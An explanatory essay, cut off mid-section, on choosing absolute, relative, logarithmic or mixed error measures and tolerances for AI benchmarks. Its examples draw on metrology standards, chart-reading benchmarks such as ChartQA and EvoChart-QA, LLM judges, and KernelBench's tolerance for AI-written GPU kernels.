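# Choosing error measures and tolerances for AI evaluation results

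## Absolute error, relative error, tolerance and uncertainty

An AI evaluation measures an AI system's behaviour in numbers, such as the share of questions a language model answers correctly or the rate at which it breaks a rule. Developers use these numbers to compare models, and companies and regulators rely on them when deciding how people may use a model. Evaluators must decide how to express the gap between an answer and the correct one, how large a gap still counts as correct, and how to state the uncertainty in the final score. Metrology (the science of measurement) and numerical analysis (the study of errors in computation) have methods for making these decisions, but AI evaluators have often decided by habit. Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the AI evaluation centre at the US standards institute NIST, that many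 evaluators do not state precisely what they have measured and that some present benchmark results without error bars.

The first decision can matter a lot. In an invented example, two models use photographs to estimate the weights of a 10 kg crate and a 1,000 kg machine.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the crate (10 kg) | 12 kg | 10.4 kg |
| Estimate for the machine (1,000 kg) | 1,008 kg | 1,040 kg |
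| Average error in kilograms | 5 kg | 20.2 kg |
| Average error as a share of the true weight | 10.4% | 4% |

Model A is about four times as accurate as model B when error is measured in kilograms, but B is more than twice as accurate as A when error is measured as a proportion. The ranking also depends on whether the tolerance is absolute or relative. If an estimate within 10 kg counts as correct, A scores two out of two and B scores one. If the estimate must be within 5%, the scores swap.

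### Three ways to express an error

In this section, x is an answer and r is the reference value, which the evaluator takes as correct. The main authority on the vocabulary is the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), whose members are eight international organisations. Its *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the core part of the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM), defines error as the result of a measurement minus a true value. Nobody can know a true value exactly, so in practice metrologists subtract an accepted reference value. In an AI benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), the answer key serves as the reference.

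The absolute error is |x − r|, the size of the gap between x and r in the unit of the quantity. For model A's crate, it is |12 − 10| = 2 kg. Metrologists sometimes use the same term for an error that keeps its plus or minus sign, which often causes confusion.

The relative error is |x − r| / |r|, the gap as a share of the reference value. For the same crate it is 2/10, or 20%.

The logarithmic error is |ln(x/r)|, where ln is the natural logarithm. It measures the factor by which an answer is too high or too low, and treats both directions alike. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes. Estimates of 200 minutes and 50 minutes both have a logarithmic error of ln 2, about 0.69, because each is wrong by a factor of two, but their relative errors are 100% and 50%. For small errors the two measures nearly agree (an answer 5% too high has a logarithmic error of about 0.049), so the choice between them matters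 only when answers are badly wrong.

The choice between relative and logarithmic error can matter a good deal when estimates are badly wrong. An estimate of a positive quantity can be at most 100% too low, but it can be too high by any percentage. Suppose a model has narrowed the answer to either 50 or 200, with equal chances. If it always answers 50, its average relative error is 37.5%, because it is exactly right half the time and 75% off the other half. If it always answers 200, the average is 150%. An evaluator who ranks models by average relative error therefore favours models that guess low, probably without meaning to. The average logarithmic error is 0.69 in both cases.

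Logarithms also suit quantities calculated by multiplication. If a cost estimate uses 1.5 times the correct number of hours and twice the correct hourly rate, the total is three times the correct cost, and the logarithmic errors add: 0.41 + 0.69 = 1.10, which is ln 3. JCGM gives a corresponding rule for uncertainties, in which the relative uncertainty of a product of independent factors is the square root of the sum of their squared relative uncertainties. Factors uncertain by 3% and 4% therefore give a product uncertain by 5%.

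### Where relative error breaks down

The relative error entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* recommends the measure for comparing accuracy across data of widely different sizes, because it does not depend on the size of the true value. The entry does not warn about two situations in which the measure fails.

Relative error works poorly when the reference value is at or near zero. If a company's sales grew by 0.1% and a model answers 0.3%, the relative error is 200%, although the answer is off by only 0.2 percentage points and few readers would object. If sales did not grow at all, the relative error is undefined because its formula divides by zero. JCGM therefore asks for a relative uncertainty only where the value is not zero.

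Instrument makers get round this by adding a fixed allowance to a proportional one. The GUM gives the example of a digital voltmeter whose maker promises an accuracy of 14 millionths of the reading plus 2 millionths of the range. On the 1-volt range, a reading of about 0.93 V may be off by 15 microvolts, of which 13 come from the proportional part. Near zero, the proportional part vanishes and the fixed 2 microvolts remain. Programmers commonly use a mixed tolerance of the same form to test numerical code.

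Relative error also fails on scales without a true zero. Someone who reads a temperature of 10 °C as 11 °C is 10% off. On the kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the same mistake turns 283.15 into 284.15, an error of about 0.35%. In Fahrenheit it is 3.6%. The mistake is the same in all three cases, so how bad the reading was is described by the absolute error of 1 °C and not by any of these percentages.

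Changing the unit multiplies every value by some number a, which cancels out of the relative error, |ax − ar| / |ar|. Moving the zero point adds some number b to every value. This number cancels in the numerator but stays in the denominator, so the percentage depends on where people chose to put the zero.

Measurement theorists classify scales by the changes that preserve their meaning. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies the usual four types to AI. The table gives Perrier's examples, and its last column follows from the algebra.

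| Scale | Harmless changes | Example in AI | Usable error measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Type of model architecture | Right or wrong |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Rank on a leaderboard | Whether the order is right |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | Ability score from a statistical model of test answers | Absolute |
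| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Training time, energy use, number of parameters | Absolute, relative or logarithmic |

The number of correct answers on a benchmark has a true zero, so it makes sense to write that one model got twice as many right as another. Ability has no such zero, because a model that fails every question on a hard test might pass some on an easier one. Twice the score therefore does not imply twice the ability. In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo object that leaderboards report scores without stating their scale. They instead use the answers to infer an underlying ability.

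### Error, tolerance and uncertainty

People use "margin of error" loosely for relative error, tolerance and uncertainty, which are different things. For example, a benchmark has 400 questions with numerical answers. On one question the answer key has 200 and the model answers 206, so the relative error is 3%. The benchmark's designers chose to accept any answer within 5% of the key, so this one counts as correct, and the 5% is the tolerance. Over the whole test the model gets 300 questions right and scores 75%. It would probably have scored slightly differently on another 400 questions of the same kind, and the uncertainty of the 75% is the range of scores that the model could reasonably have.

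Adding more questions would reduce the uncertainty but leave the tolerance unchanged. Loosening the tolerance to 10% would probably raise the score without any improvement in the model, because the evaluator would now be measuring the share of answers within 10%. In that sense, the tolerance is part of the definition of what is being tested, and scores with different tolerances are no more comparable than scores on different tests.

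Error and uncertainty are just as easy to confuse, but JCGM says they "represent completely different concepts". A result can be very close to the true value even when its uncertainty is large, as when a short test gives the right score by luck. Nobody can know the error in that case, but one can still state the uncertainty.

JCGM's *VIM definitions with informative annotations*, the international vocabulary of metrology, likewise has separate entries for the uncertainty of an instrument and its "maximum permissible measurement error", the metrological counterpart of a tolerance. The GUM does not cover how to set tolerance limits or decide whether an action is safe, which JCGM leaves to other standards. JCGM also cautions against confusing the evaluation of an uncertainty with the setting of a safety limit. Even an evaluator who knows a score's uncertainty precisely has no tolerance until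 someone works out how errors affect the people who rely on the answers.

Uncertainty affects how a tolerance is applied when a result lies close to the limit. Regulators can keep a safety margin, or guard band, between the limit and the value they accept, and the margin has to be wider when the uncertainty is larger. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities in AI safety, includes better metrology for AI risks partly to avoid large safety margins.

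Metrologists are still arguing about the word "uncertainty". The established definition is a parameter, a number that describes the spread of values one could reasonably attribute to the quantity. BIPM (2025), the international bureau of weights and measures, presented a proposal to define it instead as the doubt that remains after a measurement. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record that two thirds of about 450 people polled at a webinar favoured the change, that half also wanted more justification for it, and that the drafters of the next vocabulary kept the old wording for now. The choice of definition has little effect on the arithmetic, because one estimates the uncertainty from the same data either way.

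### Random error, systematic error and the 95% interval

If you could repeat a measurement endlessly under the same conditions, the results would scatter around an average. JCGM defines the random error of a single result as its difference from that average, and the systematic error as the difference between the average and the true value. The two add up to the total error.

Suppose a model should score 80% on a benchmark, but the grading program wrongly rejects some correct answers because of their format, so the score averages 75% over many runs. A run that scores 77% has a systematic error of −5 points, a random error of +2 points and a total error of −3 points. More runs will bring the average closer to 75%, not 80%, so someone has to inspect the grading to find the systematic error.

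The standard error measures how far random error is likely to move an average. It equals s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the individual observations (their typical distance from their average) and n is the number of observations. In a worked example in the GUM, 20 temperature readings average 100.14 °C with a standard deviation of 1.49 °C, so the standard error is 1.49/√20, or 0.33 °C. Because of the square root, halving the standard error requires four times as many observations. JCGM considers "standard error" a misnomer here and prefers "experimental standard deviation of the mean", but statisticians and AI researchers use the shorter term.

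For a share of correct answers p, the formula becomes √(p(1 − p)/n). With 300 of 400 answers correct, this is √(0.75 × 0.25/400), or about 2.2 percentage points.

A 95% interval usually extends about two standard errors either side of the result; the exact factor is 1.96 where the results follow a normal distribution. For the temperature readings, the interval is roughly 99.5 to 100.8 °C. JCGM took them to come from a distribution centred on 100 °C, so the true value is known in this case, and the interval contains it. The benchmark score of 75% has an interval of about 71% to 79%. The 95% means that if many evaluators each drew a fresh sample and built an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. A Bayesian 95% interval instead has a 95% probability of containing the quantity, given the data and an assumption made beforehand.

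The standard error and any interval built from it don't account for systematic error. If the answer key is faulty, the interval can be very narrow and the true value can still lie well outside it.

### How the GUM proceeds

The GUM grew out of a lack of consensus on how to express uncertainty, which the international committee that oversees metrology recognized in 1977. BIPM sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories. Nearly all of the 21 that replied wanted a common procedure, but they did not agree on which one. In 1980 a working group settled on the approach that the GUM elaborates, and NIST based its own policy on the same approach in October 1992. The current introduction, JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), also counts computational processes as measurements, though researchers disagree about how well metrology applies to AI.

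The procedure begins by defining the quantity to measure in as much detail as the required accuracy demands. JCGM gives the example of a steel bar about a metre long. Measuring its length to the micrometre requires specifying the temperature and pressure, because steel expands, but measuring it to the millimetre does not. For a benchmark score, the corresponding details include the wording of the prompt, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the tolerance.

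The next step is to list everything that could make the result uncertain. JCGM names ten kinds of source, several of which have counterparts in AI evaluation. Test questions may not represent the tasks people care about, reference answers may be inexact, the grading procedure may rest on approximations, and results vary between runs under apparently identical conditions. A systematic effect that nobody has recognised can't be listed, so it adds to the error but is not included in the stated uncertainty.

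The evaluator then assigns each source a standard deviation. Calculating it statistically from repeated observations, as with the 20 temperatures, is what JCGM calls a Type A evaluation. Any other method is Type B, which draws on earlier data, specifications, certificates or expert judgement. If all one knows is that the value lies within ±a, the standard deviation is a/√3, so the voltmeter's bound of 15 microvolts gives a standard deviation of 8.7 microvolts. JCGM holds that a Type B evaluation can be as reliable as a Type A one, particularly when there are few observations, since a standard deviation computed from ten observations is itself uncertain by 24%.

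JCGM classifies sources of uncertainty by the method used to evaluate them. It avoids the labels "random" and "systematic" because a source can change from one to the other. For example, an evaluator might calibrate an automatic grader once, on a small sample of human grades. The random error in that sample then becomes a systematic error in every score the grader produces.

To combine the sources one needs to know how strongly each affects the result. If the result y is a function f of inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and the inputs are independent, the combined uncertainty u(y) follows from

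u²(y) = (∂f/∂x₁)² u²(x₁) + (∂f/∂x₂)² u²(x₂) + …

Each derivative measures how much y changes for a small change in that input. When y is the sum of the inputs, the derivatives are all 1 and the formula reduces to the square root of the sum of the squared uncertainties. For the voltmeter, 12 microvolts from scatter in the readings and 8.7 microvolts from the specification combine to give 15 microvolts.

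People most easily overlook the condition that inputs must be independent. JCGM describes ten 1,000-ohm resistors in series, all calibrated against one standard resistor with an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. The formula for independent inputs gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohm for the chain. The correct figure is 1 ohm, because an error in the standard shifts all ten values in the same direction. Results on ten benchmark questions about one passage can be correlated in a similar way, and a standard error that treats them as independent will then be too small.

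The last step is to report the uncertainty. Users who need an interval multiply the combined uncertainty by a coverage factor k, usually between 2 and 3. If the distribution is roughly normal, k = 2 gives an interval with about 95% coverage. JCGM requires the reporter to state k so that readers can recover the combined uncertainty, and it prefers too much information in reports to too little.

For the 75% score, sampling of questions contributes 2.2 points of standard uncertainty. Suppose a check suggests that mistakes in the answer key could have moved the score by up to 2 points either way. Since only this bound is known, it contributes 2/√3, or 1.2 points. The combined standard uncertainty is 2.5 points, so the result is 75% ± 4.9 points with k = 2, compared with ± 4.3 for sampling alone. With 40,000 questions and the same doubt about the key, the interval would still be ± 2.3 points,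 almost all of it due to the key. Past a certain point, money is better spent checking answers than adding questions.

### Choosing an error measure

Whether model A or model B estimates freight weights better depends on who uses the estimates. An extra kilogram adds the same amount to an airline's fuel bill whether it is in a crate or a machine, so the airline should compare absolute errors and choose A. A carrier that bills each customer by estimated weight should compare relative errors and choose B, because model A would inflate the crate owner's bill by 20%, and a customer who tolerates a 4% overcharge may well refuse to pay one that large.

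The choice also depends on how errors arise. A scale that displays whole kilograms can be half a kilogram off at any load, which is an absolute error. A scale with a worn spring might be 2% off at every load, which is a relative error. An estimate made by multiplying several guesses is likely to be wrong by a factor, which logarithmic error describes best. Many instruments, like the voltmeter, have both a fixed and a proportional error and need a mixed rule.

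An error measure should suit both how the errors arise and their consequences, but these can call for different measures. For example, a crane may fail at a fixed load even though the scale that weighs its cargo has errors that grow in proportion to the weight. The uncertainty should then be calculated from the proportional error, while the limit should be set in kilograms.

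## Reading numbers from charts and the 5% tolerance

Chart-reading benchmarks apply the same error measure and tolerance to almost every number. The model sees an image of a chart and answers a question about it, such as how many people lived in a city in 2015. PlotQA, from 2020, and its successor ChartQA, from 2022, count a numeric answer as correct if it is within 5% of the reference value. Researchers call this score "relaxed accuracy".

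Most later researchers kept the 5% tolerance. Kaur, Srishankar and colleagues (2025) use it in *ChartAgent* and list seven more papers that do. They argue that it balances strictness against the ambiguity of reading values from a chart and keeps results comparable between benchmarks.

Reading a value involves some guesswork when a chart has only a bar and an axis. But most charts in ChartQA have the numbers printed on the bars, lines and slices, as Masry, Islam and colleagues (2025) point out in *ChartQAPro*, a harder benchmark from some of the people who built ChartQA. A model that swaps two digits and reads a printed 1,240 as 1,204 still scores a point, because the 2.9% error is within the 5% tolerance.

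### Why 1995 passes for 2008

A percentage of a calendar year is meaningless because calendar years have no true zero. If the correct answer is 2000, a 5% tolerance is 100 years, so every year from 1900 to 2100 counts as correct. *EvoChart* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 1995 and 2008, which are 13 years apart but differ by only 0.65%. On a chart that runs from 1990 to 2020, a model can name any year on the axis and be marked correct.

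Percentages cause a milder form of the same problem. If 98% of households have electricity, an answer of 94% passes. If the question instead asks what percentage of households lack electricity, the reference is 2% and the equivalent answer, 6%, fails badly.

Huang and colleagues corrected the rule by sorting the questions in their benchmark, EvoChart-QA, into strict and flexible ones. A strict question has a definite answer, such as a number printed on the chart, and the model must match it exactly. A flexible question asks for an estimate, and the 5% tolerance applies. Masry and colleagues made a simpler correction for ChartQAPro, keeping the 5% tolerance for numbers in general but requiring an exact match for years.

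Neither repair is complete. ChartQAPro accepts the misread 1,204, which EvoChart-QA rejects, and still applies the 5% tolerance to temperatures in Celsius. EvoChart-QA could again accept wrong years. If a chart labels only every fifth year and a question asks when a line peaked, an annotator might reasonably mark the question as flexible, and then any year would pass. A benchmark could avoid both problems by combining the repairs.

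Scores on the new benchmarks are much lower. GPT-4o scored 85.7% on ChartQA and 49.8% on EvoChart-QA, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 90.5% on ChartQA and 55.81% on ChartQAPro. But the new benchmarks also have more varied charts and different questions, so we can't tell from these drops how many points the old rule added. Measuring that would require scoring the same answers under both rules.

### What happens when the tolerance moves

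With a pass-or-fail tolerance t, a model's score is the share of its answers with a relative error of at most t. Raising t from 1% to 5% also counts answers with errors between 1% and 5%, so no score can fall, but ranks may change. Suppose model A scores 60% at the 1% tolerance and model B scores 55%. If another 10% of A's answers have errors between 1% and 5%, B needs more than 15% of its answers in that range to overtake A. Ranks therefore hold when the scores at 1% are far apart or the models have similar shares of answers in that range.

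In *QCBench*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models 350 chemistry calculations and rescored the numerical answers at a series of tolerances. From the strictest tolerance to the loosest, Grok-3 rose from about 38% to 68%, Llama-3.3-70B from about 17% to 43%, and o3 from above 42% to above 80%. The order of the models still changed fairly little by Spearman's coefficient, which measures how well two rankings agree. One likely reason is that the models were far apart at strict tolerances, where the best scored above 42% and several scored below 17%. A model with a 25-point lead can stay ahead even if the other model has many more near misses.

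The results in *ChartAgent* are less tidy. ChartAgent is a system in which GPT-4o uses image tools to find bars and axis marks and convert positions in the picture into values. Kaur and colleagues compared it with ten models on ChartBench, a set of 3,800 questions, about three quarters of them on charts without printed values. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five of the eleven at each tolerance.

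| Tolerance | ChartAgent | GPT-4o | Phi-3 Vision | TinyChart | DePlot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40.16 | 39.19 | 35.38 | 24.81 | 25.95 |
| 1% | 59.84 | 42.14 | 38.57 | 29.57 | 31.19 |
| 3% | 67.84 | 46.48 | 43.95 | 36.81 | 34.90 |
| 5% | 71.39 | 54.53 | 55.32 | 46.84 | 41.39 |
| 10% | 76.63 | 57.76 | 56.19 | 47.90 | 40.33 |
| 15% | 79.53 | 63.48 | 58.38 | 52.57 | 43.19 |

ChartAgent ranks first at every tolerance, and Kaur and colleagues conclude that its advantage is robust. The ranking is robust, but the lead over the runner-up varies from 1 point at 0.1% to 21 points at 3%. Loosening the tolerance from 0.1% to 1% raises ChartAgent's score by almost 20 points and GPT-4o's by only 3. That makes sense if measuring a bar in pixels usually gives a value that is close but not exact.

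DePlot's score falls from 41.39% to 40.33% as the tolerance widens from 5% to 10%. Every answer within 5% is also within 10%, so one entry must be wrong if all six rows of the table are based on the same answers. The 5% row looks odd for the other models too. ChartAgent's ten rivals gain between 6 and 11 points from 3% to 5%, but at most 5 points from 5% to 10%, even though the second increase in tolerance is much larger. Perhaps their 5% scores came from a separate run or a different grading step. This affects the ranking, because Phi-3 Vision beats GPT-4o and takes second place only at 5%, the conventional tolerance.

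In *WirelessBench*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026) test AI systems on engineering calculations and decisions for wireless networks. They give full credit for a number within 1% of the reference, 0.9 for one within 5%, 0.7 for one within 10%, and nothing for anything further off. When they instead required answers to be within 0.1%, GPT-4o's score fell from 68.00% to 51.82%. Their own system, which has a calculator and a unit converter, fell only from 84.64% to 79.05%, so its lead grew from 17 points to 27. Models that do arithmetic without tools often make small errors that a program running the right formula avoids.

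Not all of that lead is about precision. The team's system could look up the signal quality at a given location, which GPT-4o had to guess, and Tong and colleagues caution that they designed the system and the benchmark together. A fairer comparison is between GPT-4o and ADAS, an outside method that designs AI agents automatically. ADAS is 0.25 points ahead under near-exact scoring and 5.7 points behind under the tolerant rule. (The paper ranks GPT-4o above ADAS both times, which contradicts its own near-exact scores.)

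### When a language model applies the tolerance

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) reports much larger changes in rank. Pall tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. A small language model, phi4-mini, judged the answers to 344 of them and was told to accept rounding within 1%. Pall then reran the judge with a 0.1% limit and then with no allowance for rounding. DeepSeek-R1-Distill ranked 7th at 1%, 4th at 0.1% and 2nd with no allowance.

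The ranks make the change look bigger than it was. DeepSeek-R1-Distill's score fell from 95.57% to 94.58% to 92.36%, a total difference of 13 questions. The number of models ahead of it rose from one to five to six. Five models shared second place under the exact rule, and Pall does not skip ranks after a tie. All the models' scores fall within about 8 points, so a few changed verdicts can move a model several places.

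A bigger problem is that the scores moved in the wrong direction. Eleven of the twelve models scored lower with a 1% tolerance than under the exact rule, though a looser tolerance cannot make a right answer wrong. Something else must have changed the judge's grading. The new wording probably affected how strictly it graded in general, including on questions that involve no arithmetic. Only 92 of the 344 questions it judged were numerical reasoning problems.

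Pall concludes that a single numeric setting can reorder a leaderboard, but the results are better evidence that phi4-mini does not apply a numeric tolerance reliably. Kaur and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because it may enforce a threshold inconsistently. Instead, GPT-4o puts both answers into the same format, for example by turning "seven" into 7, and ordinary code calculates the error. When they checked 100 examples from each dataset, the formatting was right in more than 97% of cases.

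A judge can also accept errors that code would catch. In *QCBench*, a grading model accepted Grok-4's answer of −34.2 for a difference in free energy, although the answer key gives 34.2. Xie and colleagues defend the verdict as a chemically meaningful equivalence. But the sign of a free energy difference shows which way a reaction tends to run, so a chemist might well mark the answer wrong.

### Rules for values near zero

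Like any relative tolerance, the 5% rule breaks down near zero. Tong and colleagues avoid the division by zero with the formula

|x − r| / max(|r|, δ),

where x is the answer, r is the reference and δ is a small constant. This keeps the program from crashing but does little else. If r is 0 and δ is 0.001, an answer of 0.01 has a relative error of 1,000% and earns nothing.

Setting δ to 1 has a larger effect, because the error is then relative for references above 1 and absolute for those below. With a 5% tolerance, a reference of 0.2 accepts answers from 0.15 to 0.25, and a reference of 0 accepts anything within 0.05. That may be sensible for growth rates expressed in per cent. But if the answer key lists growth of 0.2% as 0.002, the same rule accepts everything from a decline of 4.8% to growth of 5.2%.

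Dividing the error by max(|r|, 1) makes the tolerance useless for very small quantities. In one *QCBench* problem, the correct answer is 3.548 × 10⁻²⁷, and the model Gemma 3 27B gave 3.54 × 10⁻²⁴, which is about a thousand times too large. The answer would still pass under this rule because the absolute difference is so small.

Programmers who grade mathematics answers can combine two limits instead. Python's math.isclose accepts an answer if it meets either a relative limit or an absolute one. Another common form is the mixed tolerance |x − r| ≤ a + b|r|, which is the voltmeter maker's rule. Both are better than a denominator of 1 because whoever sets the absolute limit, a, can choose it to suit the quantity. But the problem with units returns if the whole benchmark has to use the same a.

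None of these rules helps with logarithmic units. Engineers often state signal power in dBm, where every 10 units is a factor of ten. If the reference is −100 dBm and a model answers −109, the power is wrong by a factor of eight, but the relative error is only 9% and the formula in *WirelessBench* gives 0.7 of a point. Tong and colleagues give no credit for answers in the wrong unit or with the wrong power of ten, but neither check would catch this error, while a fixed tolerance in decibels would.

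### A tolerance based on how finely a chart can be read

If a tolerance exists because people can't read charts exactly, it should depend on how exactly they can read them. Suppose a bar chart has an axis from 0 to 500 that is 400 pixels tall, so each pixel represents 1.25 units. If a careful reader can place the top of a bar to within 2 pixels, or 2.5 units, that margin of error is the same for every bar, so it is an absolute error.

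| Height of the bar | Accepted within 5% | Accepted within 2 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11.4 to 12.6 | 9.5 to 14.5 |
| 50 | 47.5 to 52.5 | 47.5 to 52.5 |
| 480 | 456 to 504 | 477.5 to 482.5 |

The two rules allow the same error for a bar of 50. For the shortest bar, the 5% rule requires accuracy to within half a pixel, which the reader can reach only by luck. For the tallest, it allows an error of 19 pixels and accepts values above the top of the axis.

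On a logarithmic axis, unlike a linear one, equal distances represent equal factors. If 400 pixels cover the range from 1 to 10,000, a 2-pixel error changes the value by about 4.7% anywhere on the axis, so a 5% tolerance would suit such a chart well.

Questions that involve a calculation need their own tolerance. If one bar is at 480 and another at 470, the difference is 10, and the 5% rule allows an error of 0.5. But even a careful reader could misread each bar by 2.5, so the difference could be off by as much as 5. A ratio of the same two bars would be accurate to about 1%.

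Benchmark designers could work out such tolerances fairly easily. ChartAgent already locates the numbers on an axis and converts pixels to values, and similar code could store the value of one pixel with each question. Designers would still need to measure how many pixels off careful people tend to be. ChartQAPro's annotators accepted differences of less than 1% when they checked each other's estimates, which is a stricter standard than the one applied to models. However, the 1% was a rule they set, not a measurement of how accurately they could read charts.

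A tolerance of this kind shows whether a model reads a chart as well as the image allows, so an answer within it may still not be good enough to use. Kaur and colleagues note that financial forecasting may need a different tolerance from everyday questions. An analyst who needs figures to within 0.1% should get the data behind the chart, because no reader could get that precision from the image.

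### Errors in the answer key

The reference value can also be wrong, because people make mistakes when they write answer keys. ChartQAPro's annotators agreed on only 66% of the answers before they discussed their differences. Suppose a bar's true value is 100 and the key has 104. An answer of 98 is then 5.8% off the key and fails the 5% tolerance, while 109 is 4.8% off and passes, even though 98 is much closer to the truth. A tolerance can absorb a small error in the key if the model's error is also small, but it can't help if the annotator read the wrong bar.

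Mistakes in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose a model solves 49 of 50 physics problems, but the key is wrong for three of those 49. The model scores 92% instead of 98%, and three of its four apparent failures are mistakes in the key. A model that fails most questions loses less from a faulty key, because it would have gotten many of the affected questions wrong anyway.

One way to find faulty reference answers is to recheck the questions that models get wrong. Tong and colleagues did this when they built *WirelessBench*. If none of their test models could solve a problem, another model examined the reference answer and proposed a correction if needed, and people made the final decision. They skipped the statistical checks for problems that every model solved. This saves work, but it would miss a faulty reference answer if all the models made the same mistake as its author.

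Rechecking only the failures also pushes scores up, because it can overturn a fail but not a pass. In Pall's study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill came last of the twelve models under strict text matching. It tied for first when the judge reviewed only the failed answers, and came seventh when the judge could also reject answers that had passed. Phi4-mini is an unreliable judge, so none of these rankings is certain, but evaluators who review failures should also review a sample of the accepted answers.

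### The case for a shared convention

Using the same 5% tolerance does not make scores on different benchmarks comparable, so comparability is a weak reason to keep the rule despite its faults. GPT-4o scored 85.7% on ChartQA, 54.5% on ChartBench and 49.8% on EvoChart-QA, although all three use the tolerance in at least part of their grading. The scores differ because the charts, the questions and the details of grading differ.

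The argument for a fixed rule is stronger within a single benchmark. A new model's ChartQA score can be compared with older scores only if the rule stays the same, and many of the older answers may no longer be available for rescoring. A fixed rule also stops developers from choosing the tolerance that makes their product look best. ChartAgent's lead would have been 21 points with a tolerance of 3%, but a competitor could have cut it to 1 point by choosing 0.1%.

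But any rule fixed in advance would prevent this, including one that treats years and printed numbers properly. Researchers can keep reporting the 5% score on ChartQA for continuity and put a better one next to it. Calculating the second score takes almost no extra work, because the model does not have to answer the questions again. If developers also publish the raw answers, anyone can recalculate the results at the tolerance their use requires.

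## Checking AI-written GPU code against a numerical tolerance

A kernel is a routine that does arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU), such as multiplying two matrices or turning a row of scores into probabilities. Most AI systems run on GPUs, so faster kernels save time and electricity. They are hard to write, and researchers have begun to test whether language models can write them. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, has 250 problems. In each, the model is given a working routine that uses the AI library PyTorch and must write a faster one that computes the same thing.

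Two correct kernels rarely agree to the last digit, so KernelBench runs the AI-written kernel and the PyTorch version on the same random inputs and accepts the AI-written one if all its outputs are close enough to PyTorch's. This tolerance allows for rounding error, whereas the 5% rule for charts allows for the limits of human eyesight. Numerical analysts can calculate how large rounding errors should be, but benchmark designers have mostly picked a round number instead.

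### Why correct programs disagree

A computer stores a number with a fixed count of significant binary digits and rounds every result to fit. The machine precision, u, is the largest relative error that one rounding can cause, and it depends on the number format. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) lists u for the common formats and the default relative tolerance in PyTorch's testing function.

| Format | Binary digits | Machine precision u | PyTorch's default relative tolerance |
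|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 24 | 2⁻²⁴, about 0.000006% | 0.00013% |
| fp16 | 11 | 2⁻¹¹, about 0.05% | 0.1% |
| bf16 | 8 | 2⁻⁸, about 0.4% | 1.6% |

The short formats save memory and time. Many kernels store numbers in bf16 but add them up in fp32. (Some authors use "machine precision" for twice u, the gap between 1 and the next larger number.)

Because of rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, each addition gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, so the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and two programmers can split it differently without either making a mistake.

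When a program adds n numbers one after another, the rounding error is at most about n × u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error from rounding a single result. In practice the errors partly cancel, and Shi notes that growth with √n matches observations far better than growth with n. For a million numbers in fp32, the worst case is about 6% of that sum and the √n estimate is 0.006%.

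Both percentages are relative to the sum of the absolute values, which can be much larger than the result if positive and negative terms cancel. The condition number is the factor by which relative errors in the inputs can grow in the result. For a sum, it is Σ|xᵢ| / |Σxᵢ|, which is 1 if all the terms are positive but about 20 million for 1,000,000.1 − 1,000,000. The closest fp32 number to 1,000,000.1 is 1,000,000.125, so the computed difference is 0.125 instead of 0.1. Rounding the input changed it by only 25 parts in a billion but caused a 25% error in the result, which rewriting the subtraction can't remove.

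### What the test accepts

KernelBench and most similar benchmarks accept an output x, given the reference value r, if

|x − r| ≤ atol + rtol × |r|.

This tolerance combines a fixed part, atol, with a proportional part, rtol, as the voltmeter maker's does. KernelBench sets both to the same value, which is 0.01 for bf16 kernels.

| Reference value | Fixed part | Proportional part | Accepted range |
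|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000025 | 0.01 | 0.000000025 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 989.99 to 1,010.01 |

At a value of 1,000, nearly all of the allowance comes from the proportional part, and its size is sensible. Neighbouring bf16 numbers are 4 apart there, so even a perfectly rounded answer can be off by 2, and an allowance of 10 leaves room for a few roundings. If both parts were set to 0.0001, the allowance would be 0.1, and most correct bf16 answers would fail against a precise reference.

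When the correct values are near zero, the fixed part of the tolerance can be larger than the values themselves, so badly wrong outputs can pass. The first row of the table comes from a real problem in which the kernel must turn rows of 393,216 scores into probabilities that sum to 1 (softmax). A typical probability is then about 0.0000025. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that an output of all zeros passes this problem and three more of the 60 they checked. One model-written kernel split each row into pieces of 1,024 and applied softmax to each piece, so the rows summed to 384 instead of 1. It passed with a speedup of 1.74, and the team thought it was their best result for two days. They caught another kernel, which had filled in 0.3% of its output, only because its speedup of 283 was physically impossible.

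Setting atol equal to rtol amounts to assuming that outputs are around 1 in size. Agarwal and colleagues instead divide the largest error by the largest value in the output and allow 5%, so the units don't matter. This can miss errors in small entries when the output also has large entries, so they also check known properties, such as whether softmax rows sum to 1.

### Fixed, relative and hybrid limits under known noise

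A simulation in *Intervention anchors and scientific verification in synthetic vascular predictive representations* (You, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) shows why a test's tolerance needs a fixed part. The paper is about models of blood vessels, but the simulation's set-up is general. A healthy program returns the true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001, and a faulty program returns the true value with the wrong sign, plus the same noise. The paper compares a fixed tolerance of five standard deviations (0.0005), a relative tolerance of 5%, and a hybrid that uses whichever is larger.

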